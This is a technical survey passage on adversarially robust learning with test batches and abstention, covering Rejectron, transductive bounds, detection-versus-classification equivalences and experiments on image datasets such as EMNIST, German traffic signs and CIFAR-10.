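Kalai and Kanade's bound for an unmodified test set has the same formula. The square root in Rejectron's bound is absent here because this proof counts one classifier instead of about 1/ε. The adversary also can't fill the test set with copies of a single misclassified example, because each copy has to replace a different original example that can be perturbed into it.

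### Twice the radius

The proof assumes that some h meets both conditions. If the adversary moves x to x′, h must be correct on every input that could have been perturbed to x′, including inputs on the far side of x′ from x. Such an h exists if some classifier in C gives the label of x to every input whose perturbation set overlaps U(x). The set of such inputs is written U⁻¹(U)(x). If U(x) is the ball of radius γ around x, then U⁻¹(U)(x) is the ball of radius 2γ.

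The condition can fail even when a perfect classifier exists. Let the true rule label a number 1 if it is at least 0, put all the data at −0.15 and 0.15, and let γ = 0.1. A cut at 0 labels every reachable input correctly. Suppose the adversary moves some test inputs to −0.05 and others to 0.05. The original of −0.05 could lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.05, and that of 0.05 anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. A cut at 0 splits both ranges, and any cut that splits neither mislabels training data, so the learner finds no h.

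For some classes of VC dimension 1, the gap is as wide as possible, because one classifier is perfect against U while every classifier in C fails on every example against U⁻¹(U). The rule then no longer works. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reduces the required radius from 2γ to 2γ/3 by letting the learner abstain as well, though this learner may also find no classifier that meets its conditions.

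### When no classifier is perfect

For balls, let OPT(2γ) be the lowest error that any classifier in C achieves against moves of up to 2γ, where an example counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any input within that distance. The learner now computes two shares for each candidate: the share of training inputs with a mislabeled possible original, and the share of test inputs around which the candidate's answer changes. It picks the candidate for which the larger share is lowest. With high probability, its test error is at most

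2 · OPT(2γ) + a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The factor of 2 appears because h can make two kinds of error. It may mislabel the original, or it may label the original correctly and the replacement differently. Each can happen on about an OPT(2γ) fraction of examples.

If OPT(2γ) is 1%, the limit approaches 2% as n grows. Against arbitrary test examples, label noise of 1% can force the error and rejection rates to total at least 10%. Limiting how far the adversary can move each input prevents this, because most test inputs must then stay near unperturbed examples that the classifier classifies well.

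### A dimension that depends on the perturbations

The bound for a perfect classifier also holds if d is replaced by the relaxed robust shattering dimension, which is never larger than d. This dimension is the largest k for which some k inputs have the following property. For every way of labeling the k inputs, the adversary could move them so that a single classifier in C gives each input's label to all the possible originals of its moved version. The proof needs to count only such labelings because h is constant around every input it is given.

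The relaxed dimension can be much smaller than d. Suppose C contains every function that equals 1 at exactly 30 integers, so d = 30, and the adversary can shift an integer by up to seven places. A label of 1 then counts only inside a run of 15 consecutive 1s, and each function has at most two such runs. Two runs are enough to label two distant pairs of neighboring integers in every possible way, but labeling five integers 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 would take three, so the relaxed dimension is 4. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this lowers the upper bound on the test error from 33% to 4.8%.

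Montasser and colleagues state a similar refinement for noisy data, with 3 · OPT(2γ) in place of 2 · OPT(2γ), but their proof doesn't establish it. One step replaces √(2 ln 2 · H(OPT)), where H is the binary entropy function, with OPT. When OPT is 1%, the square root is about 33%. The bound with d and the factor of 2 doesn't use this step.

### The two guarantees side by side

| | Arbitrary test examples (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Known perturbations (Montasser and colleagues) |
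|---|---|---|
| Possible replacements for x | Any input | Members of U(x) |
| Does the learner need to know U? | No | Yes |
| Abstention | Necessary | None |
| Error rate | Order √(d/n), with a similar limit on rejecting honest examples | Order d/n |
| Assumption | f belongs to C | Some classifier in C is perfect against U⁻¹(U) |
| True label of the replacement | f at the modified input | The label of the original |

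The last row matters when a perturbation changes what an input really is. If a spammer paints over the banned part of an image, the result is harmless under the first definition but still banned under the second. The two definitions agree if f is the perfect classifier and the 2γ condition holds, because f then gives an input and its replacement the same label.

We can therefore compare the guarantees on the same data. Let C be the thresholds on a line, which label every point at or above some cut as 1, so d = 1. The true cut is at 0, P puts no probability within 0.2 of it, and γ = 0.1. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, log₂ 2n is about 11 and log₂(1/δ) is about 4.3. The learner that knows U mislabels at most 15.3/1,000, or 1.5%, of the test set and never abstains. Rejectron's limits are 15% for errors and 15% for false rejections.

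Rejectron can abstain on far more than 15% of the test set, because only unmodified examples count as false rejections. Suppose that 40% of P lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the adversary moves all of those test inputs 0.1 to the left. They now lie between 0.1 and 0.2, where there are no training inputs. If h cuts at 0, another classifier can cut just below the first positive training input and disagree with h on nearly all the moved inputs. Rejectron then rejects about 40% of the test set, and none of these count as false rejections.

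The learner that knows U labels all of these inputs correctly, because it knows how far they could have moved and can work out which side they came from. A cut may not come within 0.1 of a moved input or a training input, so it has to lie at about 0 or further left.

### When the perturbation sets grow

The example stops working once γ exceeds 0.1, because the data no longer leave a margin of 2γ. For γ between 0.1 and 0.2, the true cut still labels every possible replacement correctly, but the learner's rule may not find it. Beyond 0.2, the adversary can move examples from both classes to the same point, where any fixed answer is wrong for one of the classes.

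In the extreme case, U(x) contains every input. A classifier is then perfect on an example only if it gives that example's label to all inputs, so the assumption can hold only if all labels in P agree. If half the examples have each label, the best a classifier can do is give every input the same label, so OPT is 50%. The bound of twice OPT is then 100%, which every classifier meets. Guarantees against arbitrary replacements therefore require abstention, and they also need the other definition of the true label, which is the label f gives to the submitted input. If the adversary submits the same image a thousand times and half of the originals were banned, no classifier can match the labels of all the originals, but f still gives that image one label.

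### Do short moves remove the square root?

In the integer construction behind the √(d/n) lower bound, when d = 10 and n = 100,000, the test inputs are the first 2,828 of 800,000 integers, so the adversary has to move most inputs hundreds of thousands of places.

A small change to the construction makes these long moves unnecessary. The 2,828 test integers are now spread evenly over the whole range, about 283 apart, and ten of them, chosen at random, have the label 1. Every integer is then within 142 places of a test integer, and the adversary moves each input to the nearest one. The learner still loses about 0.31% whether it rejects the unseen test integers or labels them 0. Each move covers less than 0.02% of the range, and this fraction shrinks as n grows.

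So the square root remains even when the moves are very short. In this construction, however, f equals 1 at isolated integers, so moving an input by a single place can change its label. The 2γ condition rules this out by requiring every input within twice the adversary's reach of an example to have that example's label. Under this condition, the faster bound of order d · log(2n)/n applies.

### Learning without the test batch

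Most research on adversarial examples studies a learner that fixes its predictor before it sees any test input. The robust error of a predictor is the probability, over x drawn from P, that it mislabels at least one member of U(x).

When the perturbations are known, learning thresholds is no harder than ordinary learning. The most damaging perturbation always moves an input toward the threshold, so the learner can shift each training input by γ toward the other class and fit a threshold to the shifted data. This needs a margin of only γ.

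Other classes are much harder. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), by the same three researchers, shows that for some class C of VC dimension 1 and some U, no proper learner succeeds. A proper learner is one that must output a member of C. A simplified version of the construction has 300 inputs, all with the label 1 and with perturbation sets that don't overlap. Each classifier in C is flawed at 100 of these inputs, meaning that it outputs 0 at one perturbation of each. It outputs 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output 0 at the same point, so C cannot label two points in all four ways and its VC dimension is 1.

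Now pick one classifier at random and let P be uniform over the 200 inputs where it has no flaws. A training set of 100 examples covers at most half of these inputs. Any classifier a proper learner can choose that is robust on the training data has all its flaws among the unseen inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of those belong to P. On average, at least 50 of the 100 flaws are in P, so the robust error is at least 25%. The full construction repeats this for every sample size, so more data doesn't help.

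A majority vote among any three different classifiers in this class has no flaws, because at most one of them outputs 0 at any point. But the vote doesn't belong to C. A learner with the test batch can choose a classifier from C, since it sees which perturbations the adversary chose and can avoid classifiers that output 0 on them.

The learner can't use held-out training inputs as a substitute test batch, as it could in ordinary learning, because it doesn't know how the adversary would have moved them. If it leaves them unmoved and adds the one real test input, the adversary only has to find a harmful move for that input. But in the real batch, the adversary has to commit to moves for all the inputs at once, and a few successes hardly raise the error.

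The 2019 paper also proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for any U, if the predictor may lie outside C. The number of examples in its bound grows with d · d*. The dual VC dimension, d*, is the largest number of classifiers in C whose answers can take every possible combination as the input varies. It equals d for linear separators but can be as large as 2^(d + 1) − 1 for other classes, which is 2,047 when d = 10.

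Later work avoided the exponential growth by relaxing the problem. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, compare the learner with the best classifier for a slightly larger radius, such as 1.1γ. Their learner needs a number of examples linear in the VC dimension, and its output is always similar to a member of C.

### Matching the ordinary rate

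Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential factor without relaxing the problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) later published the same result, obtained independently, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. If some classifier in C is perfect against U itself, a learner can achieve robust error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n without a test batch. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even when nobody alters the test inputs.

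Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the training data and combine them by majority vote. Each classifier comes from a robust ERM, which returns a member of C with the fewest robust errors on its part of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri use every possible subset of the data.

1. Leave out one of the m examples and let the classifiers trained on subsets of the rest vote. Call the example hard if the vote mislabels one of its perturbations, and let q be the number of hard examples.
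2. For each hard example, at least half of the classifiers trained without it are wrong at that perturbation. These make up at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ classifiers, so the average classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the q perturbations. It follows that at least one in 16 is wrong at q/5 or more.
3. By Sauer's lemma, classifiers in C can produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ different patterns of errors on the q perturbations when q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ᵐ/(16(eq/d)ᵈ) subsets.
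4. A classifier is never wrong on a perturbation of an example it was trained on. Every subset that produces this pattern must omit all of those q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

The last two counts contradict each other if q exceeds 60d, so at most 60d of the m examples are hard. The expected robust error after training on n examples is therefore at most 60d/(n + 1).

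In the threshold example, this limit is 6%, compared with 1.5% for the learner with the test batch. The earlier formula has d · log₂ 2n where this one has 60d, so the earlier limit is lower until n reaches about 2⁵⁹. But the new limit requires a margin of only γ instead of 2γ.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also treat noisy data. Let OPT(U) be the lowest robust error in C against U. Their learner's robust error is at most OPT(U) plus a constant times

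√(OPT(U) · (d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

This settles a question the 2021 paper left open, whether a learner with the test batch can match the best error for U itself. A predictor that is robust without the batch can also label the batch, so the limit also applies with the batch. The doubled radius and the factor of 2 both disappear. When all the data are at −0.15 and 0.15, the 2021 rule finds no classifier, but the new learners still have a guarantee.

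The test batch therefore no longer improves the worst-case rate, whereas every learner needs it against arbitrary test examples. The 2021 learner, which uses the batch, still has some advantages. It tolerates moved training inputs, while the 2026 results assume clean training data. It also outputs a single classifier from C, while voting can require a great many. Montasser shows that a random selection of order d* + log(1/δ) classifiers is enough. But he also shows that for some classes, a learner that makes only d* − 1 calls to a robust ERM has robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however much data it has. When d = 10, a learner for such a class needs at least 2,047 calls. The exponential dependence is now in the amount of computation rather than the amount of data, at least for learners that can search C only through a robust ERM.

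These rates hold for the worst possible U. A learner may need far fewer examples for a particular U, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open how the number needed depends on U.

### When the perturbation set is unknown

All of these learners use U during training. U is easy to write down for small changes to pixel values, but not for "images that look the same to a person". *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces explicit knowledge of U with access to an attacker. The learner submits a predictor and a labeled example (x, y). The attacker either confirms that the predictor is correct on all of U(x) or returns a perturbation that the predictor mislabels.

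One of their methods starts with an online learner, which predicts labels one at a time and corrects itself after each mistake. The method goes through the training examples repeatedly, giving the attacker each example along with the current predictor. Whenever the attacker returns a perturbation that the predictor mislabels, the online learner updates. The process ends when the attacker finds no such perturbation in a full pass.

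The Littlestone dimension of C limits the number of updates. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best online learner when some classifier in C fits all the labels. The number of examples the method needs is proportional to this dimension, and the number of queries is proportional to its square. A class is robustly learnable with such an attacker if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

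Requiring a finite Littlestone dimension is much stronger than requiring a finite VC dimension. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the range where the cut might lie and declare every answer wrong. If the cut can take only 1,024 positions, the adversary can force only ten mistakes. So the threshold example, which is easy when γ is known, has no general solution in this model unless the learner rounds its inputs.

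A perfect attacker is hard to build, since real attack programs can miss some of a model's mistakes. Montasser and colleagues show that a learner using an imperfect attacker is guaranteed low error only against future attacks by the same program, provided it doesn't adapt. They also study a learner that faces a live attacker and updates after each successful attack. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of successful attacks may differ exponentially.

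An operator who doesn't know U and has no attacker to query can still use Rejectron, but it may reject most of the inputs an adversary has changed.

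## What does abstention add when perturbations are bounded?

Abstention lets a learner tolerate perturbations about twice as large. If the adversary can move each input by up to γ, the 2026 learners that label every input need some classifier in C to be correct everywhere within γ of each original input. A learner that may reject suspicious inputs needs this only within γ/2. However, the adversary can make it reject inputs that it would otherwise have labeled correctly.

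### Counting errors when the learner may reject

Robust error with rejection is more lenient than ordinary robust error. The learner must label an unmodified example x correctly, but if the adversary modifies x, the learner may either give x's correct label or reject the input. A learner that rejects everything has an error of 100%, because it also rejects the unmodified inputs.

Suppose every data point is either at −0.15 with label 0 or at 0.15 with label 1. A learner that must always answer can cut at 0 and make no errors while γ is below 0.15. Once γ reaches 0.15, the adversary can move both points to 0. A learner that may abstain can reject everything strictly between the two points and make no errors while γ is below 0.3. Once γ reaches 0.3, the adversary can move either point onto the other.

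### Why detection is worth a factor of two

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the factor of two in this example is general. A detector here is a selective classifier that the learner fixes before seeing any test input. If a detector withstands moves of up to γ, one can use it to build a classifier that always answers and withstands moves of up to γ/2, with no increase in error. Given an input x′, the classifier works as follows.

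1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search the inputs within γ/2 of x′ for one that the detector answers, and return its label. If there is none, guess.

If the detector handles an example x correctly, it labels x correctly, and it either correctly labels or rejects every other point in the circle of radius γ around x. When the adversary moves x to a point x′ at most γ/2 away, the circle of radius γ/2 around x′ lies entirely inside the larger circle, so it contains no wrong labels. It also contains x, which the detector labels. The search therefore finds a label, and any label it finds is correct.

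Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a block but correct only one.

The search makes the classifier impractical, because finding a nearby answered input is in general an intractable optimization problem when the model is a neural network that classifies images. But the construction needs no extra training data.

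Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that withstands moves of up to γ/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects x′ if the classifier's label changes anywhere within γ/2 of x′. If the detector accepts x′, the midpoint between x and x′ has the same label as x′. The midpoint is also within γ/2 of x, where the classifier is correct, so the label of x′ is correct. This detector may reject some ordinary inputs near the decision boundary, whereas the construction in the other direction loses no accuracy on ordinary inputs.

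The proofs rely on the triangle inequality, so they don't cover stickers or patches measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change. They also don't apply directly to Rejectron, which chooses S after seeing the batch and defines the correct label as the value of f at the modified input.

### A plausibility check for published detectors

The reduction gives a way to check published results. If a paper reports that a detector withstands changes of up to γ, one can compare its accuracy with that of the best known classifiers at γ/2. Tramèr did this for 14 detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, one detector for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier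 reached 30%.

Such a classifier might exist, since the construction allows unlimited computation. Tramèr doubts that a lack of computation is what limits current classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that the classifiers lack data. Weak testing is a likelier explanation, because most of the papers tried only fixed attacks, not ones designed to defeat the detector. One evaluation on handwritten digits even allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

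The factor of two fits well when researchers prove a defense's accuracy instead of measuring it. On CIFAR-10, a classifier has 39% proven accuracy when every pixel can change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and a detector has 37% when the limit is 8/255.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made the converse practical by replacing the exhaustive search with a standard gradient-based attack that looks for a nearby input the network labels differently. A CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of 4/255 was 56.4% accurate against changes of that size. With rejection, it also scored 56.4% against changes of 8/255, while a network trained for 8/255 without rejection scored 47.8%. On CIFAR-100, the scores at 8/255 were 30.7% with rejection and 18.1% without. These results are not guaranteed, because the gradient search can miss a nearby input with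 a different label.

### The price of rejecting a small change

Robust error with rejection does not count rejecting a modified input as an error, however slight the modification. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out that such rejections can cause practical problems. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over. They examined an earlier defense, CCAT, on handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of the unmodified images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5%, but for 99.3% of the images, it rejected at least one change of 0.02 or less.

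Chen and colleagues therefore assign each rejection a loss that depends on how far the adversary moved the input. Rejecting an unmodified input has a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and the loss never increases with distance. For example, it can stay at 1 up to some distance and then drop to 0, or fall steadily, reaching 0 at distance γ.

The right loss depends on the application, so they also propose a curve that can be used for any application. For each α between 0 and 1, s(α) is the share of examples on which the adversary can force a wrong answer with a move of up to γ, or a rejection with a move of up to αγ. At α = 0 this is the robust error with rejection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, which treats every rejection as a mistake. If the loss for a rejection falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the move grows from 0 to γ, the expected loss is the area under the curve.

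Rejecting every input within δγ of a classifier's decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1, gives

s(α) ≤ the classifier's ordinary robust error at distance max{(α + δ)γ, (1 − δ)γ}.

With δ = 1/2 and α = 0, the distance is γ/2, as in Tramèr's converse. A wider rejection zone stops longer moves from causing wrong answers, but it also lets shorter moves cause rejections. In the line example with γ = 0.2 and a cut at 0, rejecting everything within 0.1 of the cut prevents all errors, but the adversary can then force a rejection by moving an input only 0.05. Rejecting only inputs within 0.06 of the cut also prevents all errors, and forcing a rejection then takes a move of 0.09.

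The bound is tight in the worst case, so no method can avoid this tradeoff for all data. Chen and colleagues used this analysis to develop a training method, CPR. On CIFAR-10, CPR reduced the total loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under several rejection losses.

### Adding the test batch

Rejectron combines rejection with access to the test batch. A learner can do the same while assuming that the adversary moves each input by at most γ. In this setting, Palumbo and colleagues count an error when the learner mislabels a test input or rejects an unmodified one. In the transductive game, the learner is also penalized for rejecting honest examples that the adversary has removed.

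Their theorem assumes that some classifier in C stays correct under perturbations of up to 2γ/3. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that the learner's rule finds meets the same error bound as Montasser and colleagues' learner. That learner never abstains, but it needs a classifier that stays correct under perturbations of up to 2γ.

The proof uses the point q one third of the way from the original input x to the test input x′. Since q is within γ/3 of x, the earlier theorem applies to the points q with radius γ/3. The theorem shows that a classifier h mislabels few of these points if it is correct within γ/3 of every training input and constant within γ/3 of every q. The learner uses such an h but rejects every input within γ/3 of h's decision boundary.

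The points q and x′ are at most 2γ/3 apart, so the balls of radius γ/3 around them meet. If the learner answers on x′, h is constant on each ball, so it gives x′ the same label as q. An answer on x′ can be wrong only if h is also wrong on q. If the adversary didn't move x, then q and x′ both equal x, and the learner answers.

However, the learner sees x′ but not q. To allow for every possible q, it requires h to be constant within γ of x′. The 2024 version states that such an h is certain to exist only under the 2γ condition, the same condition as without abstention. When such an h exists, its decision boundary is at least γ away from every test input, so the learner rejects nothing in the batch.

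The 2024 version adds a case in which abstention does help. The learner uses a classifier if it is the only one in C that fits both the training data and at least one guess about the points q. Suppose C contains only the cut at 0 and the two classifiers that give every input the same label, the data lie at −0.15 and 0.15, and γ = 0.2. Only the cut at 0 fits the training labels. If the adversary moves 0.15 to −0.05, the learner rejects the moved point. A learner that had to answer could be wrong half the time, because the adversary could move every input to 0. But if C contains all thresholds, several cuts remain possible, and the learner may find none that meets its stricter condition.

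### What the experiments measured

The practical version, TLDR, trains a network to be correct around each training image and constant around each test image. It then rejects any image for which a gradient-based attack finds a nearby image that the network labels differently. The adversary repeatedly retrains its own copy of the defense on the altered test images and searches for better alterations. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. TADV is an earlier defense that uses the test batch but doesn't reject any images.

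| Defense | Uses test batch | Robust accuracy | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 44.8% | None |
| Adversarial training with rejection | No | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| TADV | Yes | 54.1% | None |
| URejectron | Yes | 14.5% | 0% |
| TLDR | Yes | 73.9% | 20.8% |

Robust accuracy counts rejecting a modified image as a success, so these figures don't show how many images received the correct label. For TLDR, the share labeled correctly could be as low as 73.9% − 20.8% = 53.1%, slightly below TADV's. With a larger network, TLDR reached 81.6% and rejected 11.1%, so it labeled at least 70.5% of the images correctly, compared with 71.1% for the best classifier without abstention. On handwritten digits, adversarial training with rejection scored 96.8% while rejecting 85.2% of the inputs.

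Most of TLDR's improvement came from rejection. When Palumbo and colleagues removed one component at a time in the 2023 version, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 73.9% to 72.5% without training on the test images, but to 51.6% without rejection. On handwritten digits, training on the test images slightly lowered the score. Training on the test images also requires the operator to retrain the network for every batch, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

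### Certifying a single answer

*Reliable Learning in Challenging Environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that attach a reliability radius to each prediction. If f is in C and the adversary moved the input by no more than this radius, the prediction is guaranteed to be correct.

The learner can obtain such a certificate by extending Rivest and Sloan's rule from points to balls. Suppose every classifier in C that fits the training data gives the same label to all inputs within γ of x′. Since f is one of these classifiers and the original is one of these inputs, the label is correct. The learner doesn't need the test batch to apply this rule.

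An adversary can't make a certified answer wrong, but it can move an input to a point with a smaller radius. The paper therefore also defines a safely-reliable region, which contains the original inputs whose predictions still have a large enough radius after such a move.

For example, let C contain the lines through the origin in the plane, and let P be a standard Gaussian. Suppose the training data determine the line's direction to within one degree. The possible lines then disagree only in a wedge that contains about 0.6% of P. About 8.5% of P lies in the wedge or within 0.1 of it, so the learner can certify the other 91.5% against moves of up to 0.1. If the adversary then moves the inputs by up to 0.1, the learner is sure to certify only those that started more than 0.2 from the wedge, which are about 84% of P.

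The paper proves that these regions can be large for linear separators under log-concave distributions, a family that includes Gaussians. It also covers test inputs from a different distribution and perturbation sets other than balls, for which the learner abstains if it can't certify an answer. For intervals, though, Rivest and Sloan's rule can reject almost everything even without an adversary, and requiring agreement on whole balls makes the rule stricter.

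### Detecting an attack and answering despite it

Tramèr's equivalence loses a factor of two in distance and requires a great deal of computation. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found an efficient equivalence that doesn't limit the perturbations, but it relates a different pair of defenses. In both, a trainer publishes a model f and an attacker with limited computing power replies with a batch of inputs. In defense by detection, the defender must raise an alarm unless f is accurate on the batch. In defense by mitigation, the defender may replace f's answers, and must raise an alarm unless the new answers are accurate.

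For classification, a detecting defense exists if and only if a mitigating one does. A defender that can detect attacks can return f's answers along with the alarm. Conversely, a detector can run the mitigating defense and raise an alarm if that defense does, or if its answers differ from f's on more than a 4ε fraction of the batch. On ordinary inputs, both sets of answers are usually wrong on at most 2ε of the batch, so they differ on at most 4ε and cause no alarm. If f is wrong on more than 7ε of an attacked batch and the answers differ on at most 4ε, the mitigating defense's answers are wrong on more than 3ε, which rarely happens without an alarm from that defense.

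The mitigating defense may still raise an alarm, so this result doesn't turn abstention into correct answers. Gluch and Goldwasser call defense by detection essentially equivalent to the 2020 model of Goldwasser and colleagues if the defense abstains on every input when it raises an alarm. But abstaining on every input also rejects all the honest examples in the batch, whereas Rejectron limits false rejections even during an attack.

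The equivalence fails when an input has many valid outputs, as in text generation. Two good models often give different outputs, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which each input has a difficulty level k, and a valid output is another input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. K training examples are enough only for inputs up to about level K.

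An attacker can feed the model its own outputs until the model produces an input it can't handle. For K = 10,000, this takes roughly 200 steps. The attacker then encrypts this input, and no efficient detector can distinguish it from the encrypted inputs that ordinary users send. A defender can still answer correctly by learning from on the order of √K new examples, because the attacker can't get far beyond level K. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, so it shows that mitigation can be possible when detection isn't, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

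### Error and abstention when the perturbations are known

Tramèr's converse also applies to the 2026 learners, which label every input without a test batch. If some classifier in C stays correct when inputs move by up to γ/2, these learners produce a classifier whose robust error at that distance is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. Modifying that classifier to reject every input within γ/2 of a point it labels differently gives the same bound on robust error with rejection at distance γ. This result assumes less about C than Palumbo and colleagues' theorem does, and the learner always finds a classifier.

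| Test batch | Abstention | Some classifier in C must stay correct up to | Limit on γ for data at ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2γ | 0.075 |
| No | No | γ | 0.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 2γ/3, but the learner may find no classifier | 0.225 |
| No | Yes | γ/2 | 0.3 |

Knowing the perturbation set lowers the error from order √(d/n) to order d/n, with or without abstention, as long as C contains a robust enough classifier. With abstention, this error includes rejections of unmodified inputs.

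Whether the learner needs to abstain on modified inputs depends on γ. In the line example, abstaining helps only when γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. In that range, an adversary can make the learner reject the whole batch by moving every input to 0.

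## How do these methods perform on real data?

The exact search in Rejectron and URejectron is impractical for neural networks, so experiments use approximations. These work well when the unusual test inputs are easy to recognize, but the simplest version has failed on inputs changed slightly to fool the classifier. Later versions, which train networks to disagree on the test inputs, are closer to the original algorithm and have been tested in more varied ways.

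### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested URejectron on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. The task was to tell apart eight lower-case letters: a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t. They trained on 7,000 images of each letter, 56,000 in all, and reserved another 3,000 of each for testing. They then built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each set consisted of the 24,000 reserved images, and the other half differed:

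- In the adversarial set, it consisted of near-copies of eight mistakes. For each letter, the adversary took the first reserved image that the classifier mislabeled and made 3,000 versions of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.
- In the natural set, it consisted of capital versions of the same letters, and the correct label for an A was the same as for an a.

They used two classifiers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, mislabeled 3.6% of ordinary letters, and a small neural network mislabeled 1.3%. Without rejection, either would mislabel about half of the adversarial set.

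They ran a one-round simplification of URejectron. They trained a second model, the distinguisher, to tell training images from test images, and rejected every image whose score was too typical of the test set. All 56,000 training images are ordinary letters, as are 24,000 of the 48,000 test images. An ideal distinguisher trained on all these images would therefore give each ordinary letter a 30% chance of being a test image. It would give the near-copies and most capitals a chance close to 100%, so any threshold well between these two values would separate the two groups.

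Goldwasser and colleagues plotted the results for every threshold. With a suitable threshold, the method rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the test set, and most of the images it rejected were near-copies or capitals. The error plotted is the error among answered examples only, a stricter measure than the test error in the theorems. The curves don't show how to find the best threshold without test labels.

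For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time, using only training data. They gave it a target of answering 70% of inputs.

| Test images | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The 76.78% figure almost certainly covers only the near-copies. SelectiveNet labels most ordinary letters, almost always correctly, so at most about 56% of its answers on the full adversarial set could be wrong.

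SelectiveNet did very well on the capital letters, each of which looks unusual on its own. It failed on the repeated mistakes. Any rule fixed in advance will fail this way if the adversary can find one error that the rule accepts and copy it.

### Doubts about the experiment

The conference reviewers of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues disagreed about this evidence. One reviewer considered the simplified method a baseline, the obvious thing to try when unlabeled test examples are available, and wanted to see whether the full multi-round algorithm could beat it. Goldwasser and colleagues left that to future work. The reviewer replied that a test on toy data would have taken little effort, and kept a score of 5. Another reviewer, who had no significant criticism of the paper, accepted the experiments as a proof of concept.

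The first reviewer also objected that thousands of nearly identical images are very easy to identify, and suggested blending pairs of misclassified images to make the attack more varied. Even without blending, the adversary could have copied far more than eight letters, since the random forest's 3.6% error rate means it mislabels roughly 860 of the 24,000 reserved letters. The adversary also chose the eight from the classifier's mistakes without considering which images the distinguisher would reject. The theorem covers an adversary who does consider this, but only if the learner runs the full algorithm.

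The experiment shows that comparing test images with training images can expose a crude attack that SelectiveNet misses. The guarantees depend on a search for disagreements, which the experiment doesn't test. Goldwasser and colleagues note that handwriting is a less realistic test than explicit images or medical scans would be.

### Small changes to traffic signs

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tried the one-round method on harder images. They used ten classes of German traffic signs and trained an 18-layer network on 63,000 images. It classified 99.63% of held-out images correctly. Two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy to 3.66% and 0.00%.

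They then gave URejectron test sets in which half the images were normal and half had been attacked. It worked as expected against the first attack. With the second, the distinguisher failed to flag many altered images that looked almost the same as the originals, and the classifier mislabeled them. Palumbo and colleagues also say the 2020 method performs poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

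The opposite problem appeared when Chen and colleagues slightly brightened the normal images. The classifier still labeled 98.90% of these correctly, but URejectron rejected them all.

Both attacks on URejectron targeted only the classifier, not the rejection step. The study introduced a stronger attack for other defenses that learn from the test batch. The attacker runs a copy of the defense and alters the test images to fool the resulting model. The attacker then repeats this, looking for alterations that fool all the models produced so far.

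None of these other defenses rejects inputs. RMC retrains the network for each test input on similar training examples, and DENT adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its answers more confident. DANN trains a network to represent training and test images similarly. TADV repeats adversarial training for every batch, using random choices that the attacker can't know in advance. The table shows accuracy on altered images, first under a standard attack that does not adapt to the defense's retraining and then under the most damaging attack in the study.

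| Defense | Images | Standard attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | Handwritten digits | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| RMC | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| DANN | Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 6.2% |
| DANN | CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| DENT | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| TADV | Handwritten digits | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| TADV | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 54.1% |

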